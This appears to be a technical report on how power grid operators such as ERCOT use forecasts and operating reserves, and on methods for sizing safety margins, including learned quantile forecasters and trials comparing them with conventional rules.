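# Safety margins for learned forecasters in the control of critical infrastructure

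## How forecasts steer a power grid

The power that plants feed into a grid has to equal the power that customers draw from it at every moment, because the wires store nothing. Grid operators, the organisations that keep this balance for a region, plan for it hours and days ahead using forecasts, which are always somewhat wrong. They therefore keep a safety margin, which is anything they hold beyond the forecast need so that an error does no harm. Most of that margin is operating reserve, which is capacity that can raise or lower its output within a stated time. Many of the forecasts now come from learned forecasters, which are models fitted to past data to predict a quantity, such as demand, on which a control decision depends. How much margin such a model needs depends a good deal on how operators use its output.

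A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Most large generators are rotating machines that turn in step with the alternating current, which in North America completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz). When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A surplus speeds them up. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the Texas grid, tells staff in its real-time desk manual to keep frequency within 0.03 Hz of schedule (ERCOT, 2025). Its control settings count each 0.1 Hz of deviation as 895 megawatts (MW) of imbalance, so 0.03 Hz corresponds to roughly 270 MW. For comparison, demand on the same system reached 85,508 MW in August 2023, according to *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments* (Khan,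 2025).

If frequency drops far enough, protective equipment disconnects power plants to save them from damage, which worsens the shortage. Operators stop this cycle by load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

Grid operators need forecasts because power plants take time to start, so they cannot rely only on watching the grid's frequency. Some gas turbines start within an hour, but a cold steam plant can need many hours, and arranging fuel can take days. Operators therefore have to decide about a day ahead which plants will run.

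### One operating day as a control loop

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts hourly demand for the next 168 hours and updates the forecast every hour. A finer forecast covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. *Item 7* (Woodfin and Billo, 2024), a briefing for ERCOT's board, describes the models behind the 168-hour forecast as neural networks and linear regressions. They predict demand from temperature, wind speed, cloud cover, the day of the week and similar inputs. ERCOT runs the same model four times with different weather forecasts, and two of the runs use the most extreme forecast for each weather zone. The spread among the four runs reflects uncertainty about the weather but not about the model, because an error in the modeled relation between temperature and demand would affect all four.

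Before dawn on Tuesday, a control-room operator reviews the competing forecasts and selects one for Wednesday. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025), an operator who sees a large gap between the forecasts and cannot tell which is right calls the load forecasting group. Before 4:00, the same desk verifies the reserve amounts for each hour of Wednesday, and software publishes them at 4:55.

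The next step is commitment, the decision to have a plant switched on and ready. After the market schedules plants, ERCOT runs a study that compares them with the forecast for each hour of Wednesday and recommends more if they fall short. It runs a similar study every hour from then on. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2035* (2026), the operator removes a recommended plant from the list and waits if the plant can start quickly enough to leave time for another look. If the plant takes a long time to start, or if reliability requires a decision now, the operator lets the recommendation stand and logs the reason.

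On Wednesday, a dispatch program takes over and computes every five minutes the cheapest way to set the running plants' output within the limits of the machines and transmission lines. Demand and wind keep changing within those five minutes, according to *ERCOT Regulation Service* by the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers. Another program therefore adjusts the output of plants that have sold this adjustment as a service. It runs every four seconds, according to ERCOT's training course *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025).

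The early steps of this loop act on predictions alone. The four-second correction uses a measurement, raising output when frequency is low, whatever the reason. ESIG describes five-minute dispatch as starting each time from a fresh scan of the system. This feedback lets a grid tolerate bad forecasts, but only as far as it can correct for them with capacity that is already running or can start in time.

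ERCOT has a timetable for when that capacity runs short. After ten minutes below 59.91 Hz, operators call the plants that lag behind their instructions and bring in slower reserve. After 15 minutes, they may declare an emergency and cut off customers who are paid to accept cutoffs. At 25 minutes, they shed load without needing a superior's approval.

### Net load and forecast error

Wind and solar plants produce what the weather allows. What everything else has to supply is net load: electricity demand minus wind and solar output. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast value, so a positive error in demand or net load means that the grid needed more than expected. For net load the pieces combine like this:

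net load error = demand error − wind error − solar error

The minus signs are there because wind that fails to arrive adds to the work of the other plants. With invented but plausible numbers for six o'clock on Wednesday evening:

| | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 60,000 | 61,500 | +1,500 |
| Wind | 12,000 | 10,500 | −1,500 |
| Solar | 8,000 | 8,200 | +200 |
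| Net load | 40,000 | 42,800 | +2,800 |

The demand forecast missed by 2.4 percent of actual demand, which is unremarkable. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026) reports an average day-ahead demand error of about 2.3 percent in the California operator's new regional market since May 2026. The net load forecast missed by 6.5 percent. Even when the demand forecast is respectable, the net load forecast can be much worse, and net load is what the other plants have to meet.

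Whether a 2,800 MW error matters depends on when the operator discovers it. On Tuesday evening it is routine, because the commitment study recommends more plants and they have the night to start. By three o'clock on Wednesday, only plants that can start in under three hours can help. At ten to six, almost nothing new can start. Suppose the running plants have 1,200 MW of headroom, meaning capacity that could respond but that nobody has bought as reserve, and ERCOT holds another 2,000 MW of reserve. Together they cover the error and customers notice nothing, but only 400 MW remains for other problems that evening, which is less than one large plant can lose in an instant.

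Negative errors, which leave too much generation on the system, are less dangerous. The operator turns plants down, and the usual cost is that of starting plants that weren't needed. A large surplus can still push frequency too high, and ERCOT has a procedure for switching plants off when dispatch cannot lower output any further.

Two things complicate the interpretation of past forecast errors. First, the weather forecast and the demand model can each be wrong. To separate them, ERCOT computes what it calls a backcast by feeding the current models the weather that actually occurred and comparing the result with actual demand, which isolates the demand model's error. Second, some large customers cut their use when prices are high, and ERCOT generally leaves those cuts out of its published forecasts because, as Woodfin and Billo explain, the forecast of a shortage is what prompts the customers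 to respond. A forecast may therefore turn out too high because it prompted customers to cut their use, as intended.

### Three places for a learned model

The most familiar use of learned forecasters is predicting demand, wind or solar output. A mistake there is an ordinary forecast error, which later steps in the day help correct and meters reveal within hours. The bad case is a large positive error discovered too late to start the slow plants.

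A learned model can also set the amount of reserve to hold. Reserve exists for what nobody predicted, but the need for it changes in ways that a model can forecast. For example, Ela notes in *Setting Operating Reserve Requirements on an Evolving Power System* that reserve against solar uncertainty is useless at night. Ela's employer, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and others have built tools that do this forecasting, with methods from linear regression to neural networks.

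An error in a demand forecast uses up margin, but a reserve estimate that is too low reduces the margin for every other forecast at once. On most days, frequency still stays near 60 Hz and no meter registers the missing capacity, so the error may go unnoticed until an evening when the reserve is needed. In the Wednesday example, a reserve estimate of 1,000 MW instead of 2,000 MW would have left the grid 600 MW short at six o'clock, even with the same demand and wind forecasts.

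The last place a neural network could be used is inside the dispatch calculation. ERCOT's dispatch program solves an optimisation problem with hard limits. For instance, a plant's output plus all the reserve it has sold may not exceed the maximum it can sustain. A neural network trained to imitate such a solver may be faster, but its answers are approximate, and even a small error could overload a line or assign 505 MW to a 500 MW machine. The instruction would reach the plant within minutes. The four-second correction would not catch every such mistake, because it uses frequency to restore the total balance, and frequency does not show which line is overloaded. Somebody would have to check each answer against the limits before it went out.

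In each place, it also matters whether people treat the output as advice or machines act on it automatically. ERCOT's hourly commitment study is advice. It starts at three minutes past the hour, and an operator must approve or reject the result by ten minutes to the hour, giving a reason for every change. The operator therefore has at most 47 minutes, less the study's run time, to notice a problem. Dispatch instructions go out every five minutes without individual approval. Operators monitor whether the solutions are reasonable, and emergency settings take effect automatically if no new solution arrives for 425 seconds.

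The line between advice and automation is blurry, however, because an operator approves the list of plants but the forecasts behind it arrive by data feed. If the wind forecast stops updating, ERCOT tells operators to notify a support group and be aware that the study's results could be skewed, but it does not tell them to stop the study. If all the demand forecasts look unreasonable, the operator has to select the most reasonable one and call for help. An experienced operator will catch a wildly implausible number, but it is less clear what they would compare it with in weather that nobody in the room has seen before.

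### What operators and utilities use in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have long been used to forecast electricity demand. *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks* describes a 1990s program from Southern Methodist University that forecast demand one to 168 hours ahead with errors of 2 to 4 percent. ERCOT uses the same horizon today. The errors are not far from California's day-ahead figure, though the systems and lead times differ too much for a real comparison.

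Grid operators' list of things to forecast has changed. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) presents a machine-learning system for forecasting the demand of large flexible customers, mostly cryptocurrency miners. Their observed demand had reached about 3,700 MW by February 2025. These customers switch off when power is expensive, so their use depends on prices and on their guesses about the summer's peak hours, as well as on the weather. ERCOT retrains the models at the start of each day. In the Midwest, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), a team that includes staff of the regional grid operator, are extending forecasts from whole zones to individual points on the network, where demand is harder to predict.

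CAISO warns that models trained on data starting in, for example, 2022 can forecast too little demand when large new customers push it up year after year. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was fitted on and those in which it is used. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* similarly notes that modern methods are accurate on average but can perform poorly in extreme weather, such as Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

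Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) acknowledges in its *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a draft for consultation, that relying on a single supplier of weather forecasts created "a critical and single source of error". It has begun to use forecasts from other suppliers as well. NESO expects wind and solar capacity to double by 2030 and the size of its forecast errors to grow roughly in proportion.

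NESO also provides the clearest example of using machine learning to set reserves. Its method estimates the uncertainty of the forecasts for each trading period and sizes the reserve to the risk NESO will accept. NESO was putting the method into operation in November 2025 and estimates a saving of £2.5 million a month, in a document that argues for the investment. Khan describes a roughly similar tool at ERCOT, a simulation that was in production by June 2025. It picks the 90 past days most like the current one and uses their forecast errors to produce a range of possible net loads for the week ahead. At that point, ERCOT still planned to add a calculation of how likely it was to need its reserves.

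ERCOT still teaches constrained optimisation for dispatch, with no learned model in its place. In December, Walton (2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* on ERCOT's machine-learning work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That work concerns a planning task, studies for connecting new projects to the grid.

Use among utilities, the companies that deliver power to customers, is harder to measure. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, and DiGangi (2026), in *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, describes a South Carolina utility that plans to do more of this. Regulators also lack a full picture. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. An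 expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

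## Reserves and contingency planning

In the Wednesday example, a forecast error of 2,800 MW left the grid with 400 MW of spare capacity that evening. If a 1,200 MW plant had failed at ten past six, ERCOT would have been 800 MW short. To make such a shortfall unlikely, operators hold several kinds of reserve, each intended for a particular kind of event and able to respond within a set time. They also plan for the loss of any one large plant or line, and for what to do if the reserve runs out.

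### Kinds of reserve

Regulation is the four-second correction between dispatches, which can move plants up or down.

Contingency reserve covers a sudden, discrete loss, usually a trip, in which protective equipment disconnects a plant at once. Some of the response has to come before any control room can act. Part of it comes from governors, which open a turbine's valves when the turbine slows down. In fast frequency response, which is quicker still, batteries or customers' equipment react to the local frequency and deliver their full response in a quarter of a second.

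Flexibility reserve covers continuous forecast error and variation in net load, such as demand that runs above the forecast all evening. Replacement reserve is slower capacity that takes over from reserve already in use.

Operators also need to keep these reserves for different lengths of time. As Ela points out, there is more uncertainty a day ahead than an hour ahead, so an operator can release some flexibility reserve as the forecast improves. Contingency reserve has to stay in place because a plant is no less likely to trip as the hour approaches.

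ERCOT buys four products to cover these needs. The purposes below come from *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement* (Mago, 2025), a paper for ERCOT's board. Most of the speeds and durations come from ERCOT's *System Operations and Control Requirements* (2026).

| Product | Event | Full response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Drift between dispatches | New signal every 4 seconds | Continuous |
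| Responsive Reserve Service (RRS): fast frequency response | Sudden fall in frequency | 0.25 seconds after the trigger, 59.85 Hz or higher | 15 minutes |
| RRS: customers on automatic relays | Deeper fall in frequency | 0.5 seconds after the trigger, 59.7 Hz or higher | Until other capacity replaces it |
| RRS: governors | Sudden fall in frequency | Seconds | Until frequency recovers |
| ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service (ECRS) | Plant trip, or forecast error within the hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
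| Non-Spinning Reserve Service (Non-Spin) | Longer forecast error or lost capacity | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

ERCOT has also adopted rules for a slower reserve product, supplied by plants that can start within two hours and then run for four. The hourly commitment study will show when to use it.

ECRS serves as both contingency and flexibility reserve, which saves money as long as the two needs don't coincide. A megawatt of ECRS that is already covering a forecast error is unavailable if a plant trips. *Operating Reserve Management*, a voluntary guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), advises operators to plan for the largest trip happening when other reserve needs are at their peak.

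### The N-1 criterion

The N-1 criterion requires the system to survive the loss of any single element. The N stands for all the elements in service. Under ERCOT's version, outside a declared emergency, no credible single failure may break up the grid, overload a line for longer than it can withstand, push voltage beyond its limits or, with a few exceptions, cut off customers.

Grid operators leave some power line capacity unused on a normal day so that the remaining lines can carry the load if one fails. For example, two identical lines running side by side might each be able to carry 1,000 MW. Together they could carry 2,000 MW, but if one failed, all of that power would shift to the other. The operator therefore limits the pair to a total of about 1,000 MW.

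NERC's binding *Disturbance Control Standard* (BAL-002) requires operators to prepare to have at least enough contingency reserve to cover their most severe single contingency, the single failure that would remove the most power from the grid. Operators identify this contingency from models of their system. Meeting the requirement alone would be expensive for a small operator with one large plant. According to NERC, some would have to set aside 20 percent or more of their capacity, so neighbours pool their reserves. ERCOT runs its grid by itself and has no such pool.

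### A large plant trips

Suppose a 1,200 MW plant trips. How fast the remaining machines slow down depends on the energy stored in their rotation:

rate of fall = (lost power × 60 Hz) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

The factor of 2 appears because a machine's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1 percent drop in speed releases about 2 percent of the energy. With 250 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a fairly low level for Texas, the frequency starts to fall at 0.144 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.85 Hz after one second and 59.7 Hz after two. After about five seconds it would reach 59.3 Hz, where relays start to cut off ordinary customers.

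Fast frequency response arrives a little over a second after the trip, and governors respond over the same few seconds. With a common setting called 5 percent droop, a 5 percent fall in frequency (3 Hz) would move a plant through its whole output range. A fall of 0.15 Hz therefore draws only about 25 MW from a 500 MW plant, so the response has to come from many machines at once. Texas RE's *Regional Standard BAL-001-TRE-3*, from the body that oversees reliability in Texas, contains rules for calculating what each plant delivered.

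Another NERC standard, BAL-003, determines how much of this response a grid needs. It gives each operator an obligation in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and NERC turns that into a starting target for reserve:

frequency-responsive reserve = 10 × obligation × largest planned deviation in Hz

In NERC's example, a small operator in the eastern United States must provide 15.2 MW for each 0.1 Hz of frequency deviation and plans for a deviation of 0.42 Hz, so it needs about 64 MW. For ERCOT in 2026, Mago proposed a minimum of 1,377 MW from governors and similar equipment.

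By now the frequency has stopped falling, but it is still low and much of the fast reserve is in use. Regulation starts to raise the frequency within seconds. The next five-minute dispatch raises the output of plants with spare capacity, and ECRS reaches full output within ten minutes of an instruction. Under NERC's BAL-002, the operator has 15 minutes from the start of the loss to return the balance to zero, or to its earlier value if the grid was already short. As the frequency rises, the governors reduce the plants' extra output, which restores their capacity to respond.

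After the frequency returns to normal, some of the contingency reserve is still supplying customers, so the grid may not have enough left to survive another trip. The operator has another 90 minutes, or up to 105 minutes after the first trip, to restore the reserve to at least the size of the most severe single contingency. In Texas, Non-Spin plants can take over within 30 minutes, and operators can start slower plants to follow them.

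### Why one reserve cannot replace another

Slow reserves cannot replace fast ones, most obviously because they start too late. ERCOT could hold 10,000 MW of Non-Spin and still cut off customers five seconds after a severe trip, because none of it would have started. Fast reserves can replace slow ones somewhat better. NERC describes frequency-responsive reserve as the only kind that could keep a grid running by itself. However, it is expensive in large amounts, and it stops a fall in frequency without reversing it.

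How long a reserve can last also matters, especially for batteries. A battery that stores 100 megawatt-hours can deliver 100 MW for one hour, which is long enough for ECRS. If demand stays above the forecast for six hours, the same battery can supply only about 17 MW over the whole period. Under the four-hour rule for Non-Spin, it counts for 25 MW. ERCOT will cut that requirement to two hours when it introduces the slower product.

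Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the ERCOT market, thinks one hour is enough. In comments attached to Mago's paper, it argues that a shortage raises prices and that owners of idle plants respond by starting them. It found that an average of more than 1,500 MW of idle capacity could start within an hour when supplies were tight. Mago replies that the monitor overlooks times when plants need longer to start, and the need to prepare for further trips. Her objection seems right for the worst evenings, because an average doesn't show how many idle plants could start when cold or a fuel shortage affects all of them.

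Reserve that is fast and lasts for hours can still be useless if it is in the wrong place. If the lines from north Texas into Houston are full, another 500 MW in the north can't help Houston. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2025) has operators respond to trouble on this route by declaring a Watch and deploying ECRS and Non-Spin. A total for the whole grid doesn't show whether reserve can reach the area that needs it, so NERC advises operators to account for transmission limits when they project their reserves.

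Each type of reserve corrects either a shortage or a surplus of power. RRS, ECRS and Non-Spin add supply or reduce demand, so they don't help if a large customer suddenly disconnects and leaves too much power on the grid. Regulation Down can absorb a small surplus, but a large one may force operators to switch plants off, and those plants may not be able to restart in time for the evening. This risk is growing. Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026) warns of large, sudden swings in demand from large computing facilities.

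### Headroom

Operators can also draw on headroom, the unused capacity of running plants that nobody has bought as reserve. A 500 MW plant running at 400 MW, with no reserve sold, appears to have 100 MW of headroom, but some of that may not arrive in time. NERC lists counting all of it as a common mistake in control-room software. A plant may have to start another fuel mill before it can raise its output, which can take more than ten minutes. A steam plant whose valves are already fully open can show spare capacity but have no frequency response.

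The amount of reserve also changes as operators use it. A plant that raises its output to replace lost power is closer to its maximum, so its governor has less room to respond to the next trip.

One dispute over Mago's method for setting reserves is how much headroom to count. The method includes only headroom that, based on past data, operators can reach within 30 minutes and sustain for four hours, and it counts 60 percent of that at night and 25 percent by day. Mago expects a recent market change to make plant scheduling more efficient, which would leave less headroom. The market monitor would count all of it, arguing that operators would use any capacity they had before cutting off customers.

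Operators would surely do that, but the monitor concedes a weakness in its argument. If ERCOT bought less reserve, fewer plants would be running, leaving less headroom. Past headroom is partly a result of past reserve purchases, so a model that treats it as a fixed feature of the grid will overestimate how much remains after purchases are cut.

### The emergency ladder

If all of this falls short, ERCOT follows steps that it and the companies on its grid have agreed in advance. The measure it watches is called physical responsive capability, a running count of the capacity that can respond quickly. Before things become serious, ERCOT can issue notices and advisories, which mainly pass on information. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) then set out the following steps:

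| Step | Trigger | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Below 3,000 MW | Use Non-Spin, then call on customers with contracts to cut demand within 10 or 30 minutes |
| Energy Emergency Alert, Level 1 | Below 2,500 MW | Start all plants that can help in time, import power, stop most batteries from charging |
| Level 2 | Below 2,000 MW | Lower the voltage on local networks, disconnect customers who sell RRS and ECRS, appeal to the public |
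| Level 3 | Unable to stay above 1,500 MW | Shed load in blocks of 100 MW |

A Watch is not itself an emergency. According to the market monitor, reserves were below 3,000 MW for an average of 82 hours a year from 2016 to 2020.

ERCOT would cut off customers while it still has almost 1,500 MW in reserve, because it needs that capacity in case another large plant fails. If operators had already used it to keep everyone connected, the frequency could fall too fast for anyone to control which customers lost power. NERC's guideline likewise advises shedding load if an operator could not withstand the next contingency.

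Before ERCOT calls on the contracted customers during a Watch, or declares Level 1 or 2 because reserves are low, it has to judge whether reserves will recover within 30 minutes. These early steps therefore depend on a forecast, and if it is too optimistic for the same reason as the forecast that caused the shortage, the response comes late. Level 3 does not include this projection. Triggers based on measured frequency also let operators skip steps, and ERCOT must go straight to Level 3 if frequency settles below 59.5 Hz.

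Manual load shedding is fairly slow. Each local company must shed a share of the total based on its part of peak demand. It must start without delay, but has up to 30 minutes to finish where it can switch circuits remotely and up to an hour elsewhere.

ERCOT relies on automatic relays to respond to a collapse that takes seconds. The relays cut off at least 5 percent of load at 59.3 Hz and at least 25 percent in total by 58.5 Hz, with a delay of no more than half a second at each stage, plus a fraction of a second for the equipment to operate. A further set can act if the frequency stays below 59.5 Hz for 90 seconds or more. Together with the settings that protect power plants, these settings are meant to cut off enough customers before the plants start to disconnect. Between 58.4 and 59.4 Hz, a conventional plant's frequency relays must not disconnect it for at least nine minutes, but at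 57.5 Hz they may do so immediately.

Some of the steps rely on the same customers or circuits, however. Customers whom ERCOT disconnects at Level 2 can't also respond automatically if frequency falls later. Manual load shedding can likewise disconnect circuits that the automatic relays would need, so ERCOT tells local companies to keep the overlap small. ERCOT ends the levels in reverse order where it can, and nobody reconnects customers without its permission, because restoring power too quickly could start the shortage again.

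### What N-1 assumes

Holding enough reserve for one large failure makes sense if failures are independent, rare and limited in size. Each assumption can break.

Plant failures are independent if one doesn't make another more likely. Shared weather, fuel or equipment makes them dependent, as happened in Texas in February 2021. ERCOT generally plans for single failures, but even in normal operation it limits power flows to allow for the loss of certain pairs of circuits together. At emergency Levels 2 and 3, it relaxes most of these limits to deliver more power, but keeps them where severe weather, a nearby fire or repeated recent outages make a double failure likely. Forecast errors can also share a cause with plant failures. Extreme cold may freeze power plants and, on the same night, push demand above anything in a learned forecaster's training data, so that one event draws on both flexibility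 and contingency reserve.

An operator has 105 minutes to recover from a large trip and restore its reserve, so it matters that such trips are rare. If a grid has 50 large trips a year, spread at random, the chance of another within 105 minutes of any given trip is about 1 percent, and this would happen roughly once every two years. If plants start tripping at a rate of one an hour, the chance is over 80 percent. Under NERC's standard, the time limit restarts after another loss, and the operator is excused from the 15-minute recovery if the combined loss exceeds its most severe single contingency. These allowances are fair to the operator, but they don't reduce the grid's shortage of power.

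The largest single failure in the operator's models sets the limit on size. A fault where a power station connects to the grid can disconnect several generating units at once, and a brief disturbance can disconnect many wind and solar plants if their electronics are too sensitive. ERCOT therefore requires such plants to stay connected through a range of abnormal frequencies. In 2017, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to study the risk of losses larger than the most severe single contingency, and to collect data on how often the restoration clock restarts.

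A forecast error doesn't fit this scheme. NERC's draft *Disturbance Control Standard* (2015) covered only losses that occur within one minute. A net load forecast that drifts to 3,000 MW too low over an afternoon is not a contingency under that definition, though it can leave the grid as short of power as the loss of two or three large plants. No single machine's capacity limits the size of a forecast error, so operators have to estimate the maximum from past errors.

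## How large a margin should be

Even with good records of past errors, operators must decide how much of the possible error to cover, and the available methods produce very different margins for the same grid.

To compare them, suppose a grid's hourly net load errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. About two-thirds of the errors lie between −1,000 and +1,000 MW. About one hour in 390 would have an error of at least 2,800 MW, like the one in the earlier Wednesday example.

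### Fixed rules

The simplest method is to hold a fixed amount, such as a set percentage of demand or the size of the largest plant:

margin = capacity of the largest plant

If that plant produces 1,200 MW, the margin is large enough in 88 percent of hours, and the grid is short in the rest. More elaborate methods also use fixed amounts as minimums. Before 2026, for example, ERCOT's rule for Non-Spin set a minimum equal to the most severe single contingency.

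A fixed rule needs no error data, anyone can check it, and a fault in a model can't lower the margin. But the margin doesn't depend on the size of the forecast errors. If a stormy season doubles their standard deviation to 2,000 MW, a fixed margin of 1,200 MW is enough in only 73 percent of hours.

### A percentile of past errors

An operator can instead sort past errors by size and cover a chosen share of them:

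margin = the value that 95 percent of past errors do not exceed

For normal errors this is 1.645 standard deviations, or 1,645 MW in the example.

To size regulation for each hour of the day, ERCOT takes the 95th percentile of net load forecast errors from the same month of the previous two years. It then adds some megawatts for wind and solar plants built since, and up to 20 percent more for hours when frequency control has been poor.

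This method uses the errors that occurred and needs no assumption about their distribution. But two Januaries contain only 62 days, so one bad storm can change the result a lot, and the result doesn't reflect types of storm that occurred in neither year. The margin for a given hour is also the same on calm and stormy days. Finally, past errors come from a smaller fleet, so ERCOT adjusts for new plants.

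The error data don't determine which percentile to use. ERCOT's older rule for Non-Spin used percentiles from the 75th to the 95th, depending on how steeply net load tended to rise, and the 68th for some night hours. For 2026, ERCOT replaced the rule with a probabilistic simulation.

### Coverage and the size of a shortfall

A percentile rule controls coverage, the share of periods in which the margin was at least as large as the error. Coverage doesn't depend on how large the other errors were. Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, a paper from EPRI, therefore add a measure of severity. It uses the uncovered deviation, the amount by which an error exceeds the margin:

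expected uncovered deviation = (1 − coverage) × average uncovered deviation when the margin falls short

This is the average shortfall over all periods, with covered periods counting as zero.

Suppose two grids each hold a margin of 1,645 MW and each have 95 percent coverage. On the first, forecast errors are normally distributed, and the average uncovered deviation in a short hour is 418 MW. On the second, the short hours come from failed storm forecasts, and the average is 3,000 MW. The expected uncovered deviation is 21 MW on the first grid and 150 MW on the second. With 500 MW of headroom, operators of the first grid could get through about two-thirds of the short hours without cutting anyone off. Operators of the second would typically have to find another 2,500 MW.

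Coverage targets are easy to misread because some apply to errors in both directions. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues aim to cover 90 percent of errors, leaving 5 percent above the range and 5 percent below it. Their upward margin is therefore the 95th percentile of errors, not the 90th.

### Holding cost against shortage cost

Comparing the cost of holding reserve with the cost of running short gives a reason for choosing one percentile over another. Suppose it costs $10 to hold one megawatt of reserve for an hour, and each megawatt-hour of shortage costs $5,000. The expected cost per hour is:

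cost = $10 × margin + $5,000 × expected uncovered deviation

One more megawatt of margin always costs $10. It saves $5,000 if the error turns out to be larger than the margin, and nothing otherwise. It is worth buying as long as the chance of a shortfall is above 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2 percent. So the best coverage is:

coverage = 1 − (holding cost ÷ shortage cost) = 99.8 percent

In the example, that means a margin of about 2,880 MW, with a total cost of about $32,000 an hour. A margin set at the 95th percentile has a total cost of $121,000 an hour, and shortages are 25 times as frequent.

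ERCOT's 95th percentile is the best choice for regulation if a shortage costs 20 times as much as holding reserve, or $200 per megawatt-hour here. That figure is plausible because the next dispatch can correct a shortfall within five minutes, but it would be far too low for the last reserve before load shedding.

Nobody knows the cost of a shortage precisely, but if errors are normal, the margin doesn't depend much on it. A cost of $1,000 gives a margin of 2,330 MW, and $20,000 gives 3,290 MW. The shape of the error distribution matters more. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 4,000 MW in the 2 percent of hours affected by storms and 833 MW in all other hours. The overall standard deviation is still 1,000 MW, so an operator who assumes normal errors would still hold 2,880 MW. But that margin would fall short in 0.5 percent of hours instead of 0.2 percent, and the expected uncovered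 deviation would be 11 MW instead of 0.6 MW. With the true distribution, the cost rule gives a margin of about 5,130 MW.

At the 95th percentile, the same operator would hold 1,645 MW, slightly more than the 1,425 MW needed. A test at moderate coverage can therefore make the normal assumption look cautious. In synthetic data for New York's grid, Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues found that the method that assumed normal errors tended to exceed its 90 percent target but underestimated the expected uncovered deviation in most zones, often by a lot.

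The cost rule also treats every megawatt-hour of shortage as equally harmful. But headroom may cover a shortfall of 100 MW, while one of 5,000 MW could threaten the whole grid. An operator worried about large shortfalls can instead limit the expected uncovered deviation. A limit of 5 MW would require a margin of about 2,190 MW if errors were normally distributed, and more if storms made the largest errors worse. According to Mago (2026), in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies*, ERCOT plans to compare different criteria for 2027 by the amount of reserve, the estimated cost and the modelled risk.

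### Learned quantiles

A single margin for all days is too large on calm days and too small on windy ones. Suppose half of the days in the example are calm, with a standard deviation of 500 MW, and half are windy, with a standard deviation of 1,320 MW. Holding 1,645 MW every day covers about 95 percent of hours overall, but over 99.9 percent on calm days and only 89 percent on windy ones. An operator who could tell the days apart would get 95 percent coverage on both by holding 820 MW on calm days and 2,170 MW on windy ones. The average margin would also be lower, at about 1,500 MW.

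A learned model can do this by predicting a conditional quantile, which is the percentile of the error given the current conditions, such as the wind forecast and the time of day. The usual training method minimises a function called the pinball loss. For the 95th percentile, it is:

- 0.95 × (error − margin) if the error is larger than the margin
- 0.05 × (margin − error) if the error is smaller

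A margin 100 MW too low gives a loss of 95, and one 100 MW too high gives a loss of 5. Raising the margin by one megawatt lowers the loss by 0.95 when the error exceeds the margin and raises it by 0.05 when the error is smaller. These effects balance on average when 95 percent of errors fall below the margin, so the model learns the 95th percentile of the errors without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

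Each percentile has its own pair of weights. With weights of 0.998 and 0.002, minimising the pinball loss gives the same margin as minimising the hourly cost in the example, because the loss and the cost differ only by a scale factor and a term that doesn't depend on the margin.

The model has few examples from which to learn a high percentile. In a year of 8,760 hours, only about 18 errors lie above the 99.8th percentile. If the model has to distinguish ten kinds of weather, it has an average of fewer than two such errors for each. The method also assumes that errors under given conditions will be about as large as they were in the past.

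Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues use a more transparent method, estimating separate error distributions for demand, wind and solar from past periods with similar forecasts and then combining them. Operators can trace each reserve amount back to its causes, but the calculation treats the three errors as independent. Their correlations in the New York data were tiny, at most 0.09, but this is an average over a synthetic year and doesn't show whether the errors grow together in a severe storm.

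In *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Shen, Chao and colleagues (2026) learn how to spread reserve requirements across zones to lower the cost of running the grid, then scale the total to reach a coverage target. On a standard simulated test grid, this cut dispatch costs by 4.8 percent compared with using the measured correlations of past errors.

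### Trials and live use

Three tests compared learned margins with the method that a grid operator was using. Sun, Nelson and Stevens (2022), in *Machine learning derived dynamic operating reserve requirements in high-renewable power systems*, worked with California data at the consultancy E3. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, built models for the British operator, now called NESO. De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, in *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, tested a method for Elia, the Belgian operator. Their results for upward reserve were:

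| Test | Target coverage | Coverage, old → learned | Average margin, old → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 97.5% | 94.4% → 97.3% | 776 → 614 MW |
| Britain, 4 hours ahead | 99.7% | 97.3% → 99.6% | 3,536 → 3,546 MW |
| Belgium | 99.9% | 99.93% → 99.90% | 1,417 → 1,365 MW |

The Belgian coverage figures are overall averages.

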